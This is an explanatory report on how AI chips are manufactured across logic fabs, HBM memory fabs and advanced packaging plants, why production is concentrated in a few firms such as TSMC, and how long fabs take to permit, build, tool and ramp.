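# Semiconductor fabs and AI hardware: why so few plants make AI chips, and how fabs are built, costed and monitored

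## What a fab does and how an AI chip is made

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers, which are thin polished discs, usually 300 mm (12 inches) across. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models, together with its memory and the package that holds the two. Data centres buy it as one chip, but a packaging plant assembles it from many separate pieces of silicon, some made in a logic fab and some in a memory fab.

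Most companies whose names appear on AI chips own no fab. *How microchips are made*, by the Dutch chipmaking-machine manufacturer ASML, distinguishes integrated companies such as Intel and Samsung, which both design and make chips, from foundries such as TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which make chips under contract for others. Nvidia and AMD are called "fabless" because they design chips and pay a foundry to produce them. Nvidia's Blackwell, in full production since the end of 2024, is a well-documented example of how such a design becomes a machine.

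### In the logic fab

TSMC makes Blackwell's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Work starts with a blank wafer, which a supplier has sliced from an ingot of 99.99% pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. A tool, as fabs call any manufacturing machine, deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography scanner then shines light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. In the more common type of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, so a developing bath washes them away and leaves the film beneath them bare. An etcher removes the bare film with gases or liquid chemicals. For some layers, another tool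 fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which creates transistors, the electronic switches that do the computing. The fab then removes the remaining resist, cleans and inspects the wafer, and deposits the next film.

Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML puts the total number of manufacturing steps in the hundreds and Li puts it in the thousands, probably because they define a step differently.

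Lithography determines how small the transistors can be, and it comes in two main kinds. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm, than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind and prints finer features. EUV scanners focus their light with mirrors instead of the lenses used in DUV scanners. A fab with EUV still needs DUV for the coarser layers, because it reserves its EUV scanners for the layers with the smallest features. Multiple patterning produces finer detail than one exposure allows by building up a single layer's pattern in two or four rounds of patterning and etching, which adds steps to the process.

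All of this happens in a cleanroom because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. Most chipmakers allow at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm per cubic metre of air, and none larger. A clean, modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles per cubic metre, according to ASML. The plant filters and recirculates the air continuously, and robots carry the wafers from tool to tool.

Manufacturers divide their technology into generations, called process nodes, and name each one in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the chip. The leading AI chips of 2025 used nodes between 5 nm and 3 nm, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing power for AI. Amazon's Trainium2 used 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 used 3 nm. TSMC markets the process for Nvidia's Blackwell chips as 4 nm, but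 it belongs to the 5 nm family, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* prices it as 5 nm. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moved to 3 nm.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, falling as dies get larger. Much of that fall occurs because a wafer holds fewer large dies, so each defect ruins a larger share of them. If ten defects each land on a different die, a wafer with 600 small dies has 590 that work, a yield of 98%, while a wafer with 60 large dies has 50, a yield of 83%. AI chips are at a disadvantage here because their dies are very large. TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart to study their construction, found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell model, contains two reticles' worth of silicon, in two dies that are each about as large as a scanner can print in one exposure.

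The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completed about 400,000 wafers at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month, most of them for phones and other non-AI products. Because a wafer spends months inside the fab, starts exceed completions when a plant is expanding.

After the last layer is done, testers check the circuits, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, and only the working dies go on to the next step.

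### Memory and packaging

To become an AI chip, a working logic die needs memory close beside it that can deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from a different kind of fab and is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Their fabs use the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching as logic fabs, but with their own processes, and then stack the finished dies. TechInsights counted eight HBM stacks in the B200, each with eight memory dies above a controller die, for a total of 72 dies, compared with two for the logic.

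Advanced packaging joins processor and memory in one unit. TSMC's version for AI chips is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them through many short links. Conventional packaging cannot place these connections close enough together. The interposer sits on a substrate, a baseboard that carries signals between the chip and the rest of the computer.

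Nvidia showed the operation in a film at a Taipei trade fair in May 2025, and the transcript *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* includes the narration. TSMC or one of two packaging companies, SPIL and Amkor, attaches 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks to one interposer wafer. Each B200 uses two dies and eight stacks, so the wafer holds enough for 16. Baking, moulding and curing then fix the parts in place.

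Packaging has its own yield, which Epoch AI assumes is 95 to 99% for the mature form of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer form that Blackwell uses. A failure at this stage is expensive because it wastes good logic dies and good memory along with the package. Analysts also state packaging capacity in wafers per month, but this figure counts wafers passing through the packaging line and doesn't directly measure how many logic wafers a fab processes.

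The plants don't have to be near each other, either. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona. Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* describes the event as the start of volume production there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S* pointed out that the silicon still had to travel to Taiwan for packaging. All of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan at the time, according to the trade publication I-Connect007, which expected Amkor to open a packaging plant in Arizona, then under construction, in 2027 or 2028.

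### From package to server

The remaining steps are closer to ordinary electronics manufacturing, though on a large scale. In Nvidia's film, the packaged chips go first to KYEC, a Taiwanese testing company, which runs them for several hours in ovens at 125 degrees Celsius to expose weak ones. At Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, robots place more than 10,000 components on each circuit board. Boards, liquid cooling and networking parts go into trays, which go into a rack the size of a large refrigerator. One Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's AI processors, named for their origin in computer graphics) through 5,000 copper cables. The rack has 1.2 million components and weighs 1,800 kg.

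Rubin racks follow the same pattern. Bruyas (2026) reported in June that they had entered full production and that their components were being assembled at 25 factory sites in Taiwan. By the start of December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Each rack has 72 GPUs and each GPU has eight HBM stacks, so 1,000 racks need 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks.

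### How long it takes

Epoch AI estimates how long before shipment each plant does its part:

| Plant | What happens there | Time before the finished chip ships |
|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | Repeated deposition, lithography, etching and cleaning produce the logic dies | About 16 weeks |
| Memory fab | The same cycle produces DRAM dies, which the manufacturer stacks into HBM | At least 8 weeks, since packaging cannot start without it |
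| Packaging plant | CoWoS joins logic dies and HBM on an interposer | About 8 weeks |

The figure for logic is the least settled of the three. In its models, Epoch AI assumes 16 weeks in one analysis, 12 in its *FAQ* and 10 (with a range of 8 to 14) in its *Methodology*. The 10 weeks start once the wafer is complete, so they exclude its time in the fab. They cover one to four weeks of testing and cutting, then about eight weeks of packaging, final assembly and more tests. Epoch AI does not say when the other two periods start. ASML and Li both say a chip takes three to four months to make, though neither figure is specific to AI chips. If most of that time is spent in the fab, an AI chip takes roughly half a year from blank wafer to shipment.

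On the 16-week estimate, a chip that ships in mid-December 2026 enters packaging around the third week of October, and its logic dates from late August. Wafers counted at the fab and finished chips counted in the same month therefore come from different batches. Epoch AI gives the example of Blackwell chips that had logic dies at the end of September 2025 but no memory or package yet. A count of logic wafers would include them, but a count of AI chips would not.

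### Why governments take an interest

Governments care about fabs because computing power is a physical input to AI, and chips are harder to copy and share than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that outsiders can notice large concentrations of it, a supplier can withhold it, and officials can count it. To add up chips of different designs, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing performance of a single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit or monitor the making, holding or use of AI chips. It would need verification, the means by which one party checks another's compliance. Some of those means, such as inspectors inside a fab, require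 the consent of the state under inspection. Others, called national technical means, are satellites and other ways of collecting information that a state can use without the other side's permission.

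## Why so few plants can make AI chips

Making an AI chip takes EUV scanners, an advanced logic fab, an HBM fab and an advanced packaging plant, and very few companies can supply any of the four. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only companies that use them to produce logic in volume. Three companies make nearly all HBM, and TSMC does most of the packaging.

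### The producers and their sites

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's production at advanced nodes. Its share of the whole foundry business is lower because that business includes older and simpler chips. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC at 75% of foundry revenue, followed by Samsung with 6% and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest foundry, with 5%. Foundry figures exclude most of Intel's production because Intel makes those chips for itself.

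Plants are harder to count than firms, because TSMC uses the word "fab" for a whole site with several large factory buildings, which it calls phases. TSMC's *Fab Capacity* lists nine fabs for 300 mm wafers, including those of its subsidiaries, but several of these make only older chips. Four sites produce at 5 nm or newer. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) gave their status in June:

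| TSMC site | Nodes in production | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan, Taiwan | 5 nm and 3 nm | Four phases at each node |
| Fab 20, Hsinchu, Taiwan | 2 nm | Two phases increasing output |
| Fab 22, Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | One phase increasing output, two more due to start by the end of the year |
| Fab 21, Phoenix, Arizona | 4 nm | One phase in production, one receiving tools, two under construction |

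The leading AI chips of 2026 use the 5 nm and 3 nm families, so most of their logic comes from TSMC's Fab 18, with a smaller amount from its Phoenix site. Samsung produces at comparable nodes in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea, and Intel does so in Oregon, Ireland and Arizona. The three companies have nine such sites in total.

HBM comes from about six places. SK Hynix makes it at Icheon and Cheongju, Samsung at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, and Micron mainly at Hiroshima in Japan and Taichung in Taiwan. Nvidia certified all three in June 2026 to supply HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites early estimates that SK Hynix will have 60 to 70% of the Rubin supply and Samsung 20 to 30%, which leaves Micron 20% at most. But Samsung led the overall DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, with 38% of revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM市場3Q26營收年增369%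 三星市佔38%居冠* (2026).

Tom's Hardware counts 11 TSMC packaging plants in six places in Taiwan: Hsinchu, Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan. Some specialise in other kinds of packaging, and CoWoS capacity varies among the rest. TSMC converted one of the Tainan plants from an LCD factory, and the trade press expected that plant alone to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, compared with 35,000 to 40,000 for all of TSMC's plants together at the end of 2024. When TSMC has no spare capacity, customers turn to SPIL, Amkor or Intel, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026). Intel's alternative, EMIB, connects the dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer.

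### Which plants limit output

Because an AI chip needs all of these components, the scarcest one determines how many chips the industry can finish. Epoch AI looked for the scarcest component by comparing how much of each the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025 with how much the world produced.

To find consumption, it estimated the number of chips from company revenue and average prices, and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. Die sizes, yields and the amount of memory per chip then showed how much of each component those chips had required. Supply needed a different method for each component:

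- For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from 3 to 5 nm by estimated wafer prices and scaled the result up to include other producers. This gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- For HBM, it used Micron's public estimates of the size of the market, which came to about $31.6 billion.
- For CoWoS, it interpolated between analysts' year-end figures for capacity and reached 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

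Epoch AI shifted each component's supply period to allow for the lag before shipment, then repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

The four designers used over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. That share was roughly 400,000 wafers a year, or 32,000 to 35,000 a month. Tom's Hardware puts the full capacity of Intel's newest fab, Fab 52 in Arizona, at around 40,000 a month. One fab of that size, with TSMC's process and yields, could have produced all the logic these designers needed in 2025.

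Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits that year. AI chip designers who wanted more logic could bid for wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops, but almost nobody else was using CoWoS or HBM, so making more AI chips required more packaging and memory capacity. The evidence is stronger for packaging. Epoch AI measured CoWoS supply as capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It measured HBM supply by market value, which AI designers would dominate even if some HBM lines stood idle, because few other products use HBM.

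Epoch AI did not track some designers, including Huawei, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. Their consumption is part of a remainder that also includes unused capacity and errors in the model. Epoch AI considers its annual totals more reliable than its quarterly ones and says the annual totals agree with several independent industry estimates.

The main constraint on AI chip production has changed since early 2025. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and TSMC responded by nearly doubling capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, during 2025. In April 2026 TrendForce still described CoWoS as chronically short. By July TechSoda judged that the packaging shortage had eased and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was now holding back deliveries. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* attributes the shortage to both memory and advanced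 logic.

Logic capacity became scarce partly because AI chip designers moved to 3 nm. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newest chips use this node, where they compete with phone makers for a smaller pool of capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, The Decoder reports. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which also covers 5 nm and counts only four companies' AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found that customers had booked all of TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm capacity in the second quarter, and Counterpoint Research found that 3 nm was still full in the third.

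Smartphone production remains the main source of 3 nm wafers that could be redirected to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that redirecting a quarter of those wafers would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. These would fill about 9,700 racks, or more than nine months of shipments at 1,000 racks a month. Memory for them would be harder to find, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM. The 3 nm phases of Fab 18 and the HBM lines of three companies are therefore the plants that most limit AI chip output at the end of 2026.

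### Why production concentrates

A fab's owner pays for the building and tools whether or not customers fill it, so each wafer costs less to make in a busy fab than in a quiet one. TSMC also reports an advantage from size. It rates operating costs as high for fabs that process about 10,000 wafers a month, medium for about 25,000 and low for more than 100,000, and it rates the largest fabs as the fastest and most flexible. The company gives no figures for these ratings, but its investments are consistent with them.

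*TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reported that TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026. TrendForce put Samsung's foundry revenue at $3.26 billion in the second quarter, or about $13 billion a year at that rate. TSMC could therefore spend almost five times as much on new capacity as Samsung's foundry takes in. Samsung can subsidise its foundry from its memory profits, but a company without another large business could not keep up for long.

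An established producer can also reuse tools it already owns, while a newcomer has to buy them all. According to Tom's Hardware, 3 nm production uses 85 to 90% of the same tools as 5 nm, and TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm lines to relieve the shortage.

Volume also improves yield. Engineers find the causes of defects by processing wafers, measuring them and adjusting the tools, so the company that makes the most wafers has the most data. TSMC planned to start 2 nm production in five phases within the node's first year. Its phases share process recipes and a central control system, so engineers who solve a problem in Hsinchu can apply the solution in Kaohsiung. TSMC says that yield at 2 nm is improving faster than it did at 3 nm, even though the new transistors are more complex.

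Samsung has had the opposite experience. In every quarter from Q3 2025 to Q3 2026, Counterpoint Research said the company's main task was improving its 2 nm yield, which it linked to winning orders. Low yield deters customers, and with fewer customers Samsung has fewer wafers to learn from. A fab with a 40% yield must also process twice as many wafers as one with an 80% yield to deliver the same number of working chips.

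ASML has no rival in EUV scanners, because Nikon and Canon, which compete with it in DUV, abandoned EUV. ASML in turn depends on a single company, Zeiss of Germany, for its mirrors. The governments that license ASML's exports therefore have a veto over who can build an EUV fab, and they have used it against China. ASML's monopoly does not explain why TSMC is so far ahead of Samsung and Intel, since all three buy the same scanners.

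Part of that lead comes from chip designs being tied to one foundry's process. A foundry gives its customers design rules and ready-made circuit blocks for each process, and engineers lay out the chip to fit them, so a layout for TSMC's 3 nm process will not work at Samsung or Intel. To switch, the designer must redo the physical layout, pay for a new set of reticles and test the result, while competitors bring out their next product. Customers must approve even a new fab that runs a familiar process. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that customers must qualify their designs on the new Phoenix lines before relying on them. TSMC's common recipes make such moves cheaper within the company, so a customer can get a second site without leaving TSMC.

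A rival foundry can do little to win chip designers away from TSMC by cutting prices. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up only 13% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, compared with 63% for memory. A foundry that charged 20% less than TSMC for wafers would therefore reduce total component costs by less than 3%. Few designers would risk a late product or a poor yield to save so little.

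The last cause is knowledge that engineers carry with them and cannot fully write down, such as how a particular etcher drifts between cleanings or which of several hundred measurements gives early warning of a bad batch. Outsiders can't measure this knowledge, and it is hard to separate from accumulated yield data, but companies pay heavily to get it. Before SMIC reached 7 nm, it hired Liang Mong Song, who had led process development at TSMC and then Samsung. *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Terafab, the chip plant that Elon Musk's companies plan in Texas, also hired an experienced engineer, Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel running fabs in Arizona.

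### How far production is spreading

TSMC's project in Phoenix is further along than any other attempt to make leading chips in a new place. Its first fab has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. Tom's Hardware reported that its capacity would grow 1.8-fold in 2026. The second fab is due to start 3 nm production in the second half of 2027, and TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026. TSMC plans six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre there, and in July it announced several more.

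TSMC's Arizona site adds a country where advanced chips are made, but not another firm that can make them. For now it handles only the first part of the process, since TSMC began early work on its first packaging plant there only in 2026. TSMC is also expanding faster in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware infers that the company will have capacity for about 90,000 wafer starts a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026. TSMC intends to increase this capacity by 70% a year through 2028, which would bring it to about 260,000. Most of that will be in Taiwan, where TrendForce (2025) reported plans for seven 2 nm fabs and possibly ten. The Arizona site is not due to make 2 nm chips in volume until the end of the decade. A blockade or earthquake in Taiwan would therefore interrupt most advanced production even if TSMC meets every Arizona target.

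TSMC could also make chips in Japan on processes as advanced as 3 nm. It has upgraded its plans for a second fab at Kumamoto, which was originally going to use a 7 nm process, but Tom's Hardware listed construction as stalled.

Samsung's plant at Taylor, Texas, would also add a building in the United States for a firm that already makes advanced logic. Samsung announced the plant in 2021 and hoped to begin production in 2024, but it was slow to find customers. It then changed the plan to 2 nm, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip. TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) noted progress at Taylor in August, and Counterpoint Research's account of Samsung's yields suggests that the process matters more than the building. If Samsung gets the process right, AI chip designers will have a real second source of leading-edge logic, in Korea as well as Texas.

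Intel has the money, scanners and experience to make AI chips, but it does little manufacturing for outside customers. Its Fab 52 runs the 18A process, which competes with TSMC's most advanced nodes, and the fab's capacity would have been enough to make the logic chips used for AI in 2025. Intel uses it mainly for its own processors. Intel's foundry division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, but only $307 million of that came from outside customers, mostly for packaging. Tom's Hardware calculates that TSMC earns more than 17 times as much as Intel from processes that use EUV. If chip designers chose Intel's process, the company could become another supplier of AI chips without opening a new fab, but so far they have shown more interest in its packaging.

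Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, and the Japanese government provides most of its money. In July 2025 it made its first working 2 nm transistors on a pilot line at Chitose, in Hokkaido, using technology from IBM, and it aimed for volume production in 2027. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, wants to process wafers one at a time at every step, where other fabs handle some steps in batches of 25. This should deliver chips sooner but uses the tools less efficiently, so Rapidus is pursuing customers who value speed. It has yet to show that it can produce at scale.

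Terafab is the most ambitious project and the least far along. Tesla and SpaceX want logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site, which no company now combines for AI chips. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reported the initial plan in August. By October, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), the plan was for Terafab to license 14A, the successor to Intel's 18A, and for Musk's team to build and run the plant. Terafab had reportedly begun to order tools from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, which also equip the other chipmakers.

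TSMC may also take part in Terafab. DIGITIMES's *台積電3Q26法說* (2026) reported that its chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed on 15 October that the two sides had talked. HardverFokusz.hu described a possible deal in which TSMC would help build and maintain the plant and rent some of its capacity, but would not license its own process. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives targets of 2027 for test chips and 2028 for the next stage. Rapidus and TSMC's first Arizona fab each either took longer than that to go from announcement to volume production or have not yet reached it, even though TSMC was using a process it already knew. Even if Terafab succeeds, it will add an operator that depends on Intel's process, ASML's scanners and perhaps TSMC's engineers.

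China is building a separate supply chain. ASML has never been able to sell EUV scanners there, so SMIC uses DUV scanners and multiple patterning to make 7 nm chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Multiple patterning adds steps, which take up more tool time and create more chances for defects. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a newer SMIC process in a Huawei phone chip and judged it better than 7 nm but behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC's main advanced fabs are in Shanghai, and Huawei has reportedly supported other production lines in Shenzhen since 2022. Estimates of how many AI chips they produce vary widely, mainly because outsiders disagree about yield.

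SMIC's sales are a poor guide to its advanced production. Its revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 to more than $3 billion, close to Samsung's foundry revenue. But TrendForce attributes the growth to chips for PCs, memory products and the supporting electronics in AI servers. A foundry can grow quickly in these markets without making many more AI processors.

Memory is a second constraint on China. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of HBM that Epoch AI could not assign to the four American designers rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. Those stocks are finite, so until CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, can produce enough of the HBM it is developing, Huawei's output will depend on memory as well as on SMIC's logic. Even so, China is the only country new to the industry where new firms are working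 on logic, memory and packaging at the same time, outside the control of the companies and governments that supply everyone else.

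## How a fab is built and how long it takes

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp, or raise output to the planned level. He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, and said there were no shortcuts. His estimate assumes that the owner already has a working process. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new node takes five to seven years, which includes developing the technology, building the capacity and ramping it up.

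Part of the reason is the amount of work. Exyte, an engineering company that has helped build close to 300 fabs, described a large one at an industry conference, and Semiconductor Digest reported the figures. The cleanroom covers 40,000 square metres, more than five football pitches, and holds 2,000 tools. The project uses 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 9,000 km of cable, and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each worker works 2,000 hours a year, a two-year build needs 7,500 to 10,000 people on average. Each tool has about 50 connections to power, water, gases, chemicals and exhaust. Semiconductor Digest puts the total at over 50,000 connections, but 2,000 tools with 50 each would have 100,000.

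The stages overlap, and their length depends heavily on the country. The permit and construction times in the table come from Exyte, and the ramp time comes from Wei. The range for tools draws on the data comparison and the record of TSMC's Arizona fabs later in this section.

| Stage | Usual duration | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits, before construction starts | 6 months in Taiwan, 14 in the US | Air permits, environmental reviews, zoning, local opposition |
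| Foundations, shell, cleanroom and utility plants | 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the US | Shortage of skilled trades, daytime-only work, late power or gas supply |
| Tool delivery, hook-up and qualification | 6 to 12 months, but almost 2 years at TSMC's first Arizona fab | Late tools, too few trained installers, defects |
| Ramp to full volume | 1 to 2 years | Low yield, weak demand, slow approval by customers |

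### From the site to the finished building

A fab needs a lot of land. TSMC's two Phoenix campuses cover a combined 2,000 acres, or about 8 square kilometres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the other requirements. The site should be well away from highways, railways and airports, whose vibration disturbs the tools, yet close enough to an international airport for deliveries. It needs trained workers nearby and room for suppliers of gases and chemicals. A modern fab uses about 19 million litres of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. VerWey also lists ground free of earthquakes, but Taiwan and Japan have built many fabs despite their earthquakes, so owners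 evidently treat them as an engineering problem.

American projects lose time on permits before construction starts. VerWey cites a White House finding that permits under the Clean Air Act can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. Full federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. These reviews apply only to a "major federal action", and VerWey worried that fabs would count as one if they received subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chipmaking. Congress later exempted certain fabs from the reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

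Local objections can delay a project as much as federal ones. Residents near Peoria, Arizona, fought Amkor's packaging plant over its water use, and Tom's Hardware listed Micron's New York fab and SK Hynix's HBM plant in Indiana among other projects that permits or protests had delayed. In Malta, New York, GlobalFoundries had to wait for two town boards to change their zoning. Local officials there were still processing the permits from a makeshift trailer in 2022, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

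Some governments do this work before a company arrives. Singapore has four industrial estates with roads and power already in place, and some include empty buildings with chilled water, bulk gas and vibration control. An owner who moves into one of these buildings skips much of the first stage and part of the second.

Builders start by pouring a thick foundation, often on piles, and setting closely spaced columns on it to carry a very stiff cleanroom floor. The floor has to be stiff because a lithography scanner must place each layer to within nanometres, and vibration from footsteps or a passing lorry can spoil its work. A common engineering standard for the most sensitive tools limits floor vibration to about 3 micrometres per second. Builders then put up the shell, a frame with long roof trusses, around this structure. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, crews finished the frame about 15 months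 after groundbreaking.

Fans in the cleanroom ceiling push filtered air down past the tools and through holes in the floor into the storey below, called the sub-fab. The air then returns through shafts at the sides. The sub-fab also holds vacuum pumps, power supplies, chillers and equipment that cleans exhaust gases. Putting this equipment there keeps its dirt and vibration away from the wafers. Fitting out the cleanroom is slow because crews must follow stricter cleanliness rules as the room nears completion, and they cannot easily reopen a finished ceiling or wall.

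Other contractors meanwhile build the electrical substation and the plants for purified water, nitrogen, chilled water and waste treatment. The tools can't run until most of these are working, so a delay in one can leave a finished cleanroom idle. Power must also be reliable. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon lost several weeks of production. A few facilities can be finished after production starts. TSMC, for example, expects to complete its water reclamation plant in Arizona in 2028, more than three years after the first fab there began volume production.

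### Tools, qualification and ramp

Chipmakers order the tools with the longest lead times during construction or earlier. An EUV scanner takes a year or more from order to delivery. ASML sold 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024. In 2022, ASML set out to raise its capacity to 90 a year by 2025 or 2026.

By a rough calculation, one fab could need nearly a third as many EUV scanners as ASML sold in 2024. Suppose the fab starts 40,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and a scanner completes 2,000 exposures a day. The fab then needs 800,000 exposures a month and each scanner provides 60,000, so the fab needs 13 or 14 scanners.

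TSMC has become more concerned about tool supply during 2026. In April, Wei said the company was trying to bring deliveries forward. In July, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks because TSMC plans with its suppliers well in advance. By October, Huang called tool supply tight, according to the transcript 张 published in *台积电法说会*. Planning ahead helps TSMC keep its place in the queue for tools, which a newcomer would not have.

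VerWey reports that ASML ships one EUV scanner in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Installers reassemble each tool, connect it and test the pipes for leaks and contamination. To make 100,000 connections in eight months, they would have to finish about 400 a day. Specialists in high-purity piping are scarce outside regions that build fabs continually, so this stage is prone to delay in a new location.

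Engineers then qualify the fab. They check that each tool deposits, etches or prints evenly and adds no particles, then run test wafers through the complete process. An error in an early layer may not show up until the final electrical test, about three months later. Engineers shorten the wait by testing parts of the sequence separately, but they still need complete wafers to show that the whole process works.

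During the ramp, the owner adds tools in batches and engineers work on yield while customers approve their designs. Permits can still matter at this stage. Intel obtained a flexible air permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, which let it make 150 to 200 changes to tools and processes without a separate federal review for each, as long as total emissions stayed under an agreed limit. According to VerWey, this saved Intel "hundreds of business days".

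### Two sets of construction times

VerWey used an industry database to find when 635 fabs on new sites started construction and production, all between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days, or 22 months, after construction began. Exyte counts from the start of permitting and design instead, and gives 38 months for the US and 19 for Taiwan. Tom's Hardware published the breakdown, which lets readers compare the two.

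| Region | Construction start to production (VerWey) | Permits and design before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 6 months | 13 months |
| Europe | 690 days (23 months), with the Middle East | 10 months | 24 months |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | – | – |
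| United States | 736 days (24 months), for all the Americas | 14 months | 24 months |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | 7 months | 16 months, for Singapore and Malaysia |

It is unclear which milestone Exyte's timelines end at. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 38 months run until a fab can start producing wafers, but Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes the 19 months in Taiwan as ending at "handover", when the builder passes the facility to its owner. Handover is more plausible, because otherwise Taiwanese companies would be putting up the building, installing some 2,000 tools and qualifying them all within 13 months, whereas VerWey's average for Taiwan in the 2010s was 642 days, or 21 months.

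If Exyte's figures stop at handover, the two sets of figures are fairly consistent. In the 2010s, American fabs averaged 918 days, or 30 months, from groundbreaking to production. Subtracting Exyte's 24 months of construction leaves six months for tools and qualification. The same subtraction for Taiwan leaves eight months. Adding the time before groundbreaking gives about 44 months from the start of permitting to first production in the US and 27 months in Taiwan. These totals are approximate because only 22 American projects fall in that decade and Exyte is describing newer and probably larger fabs.

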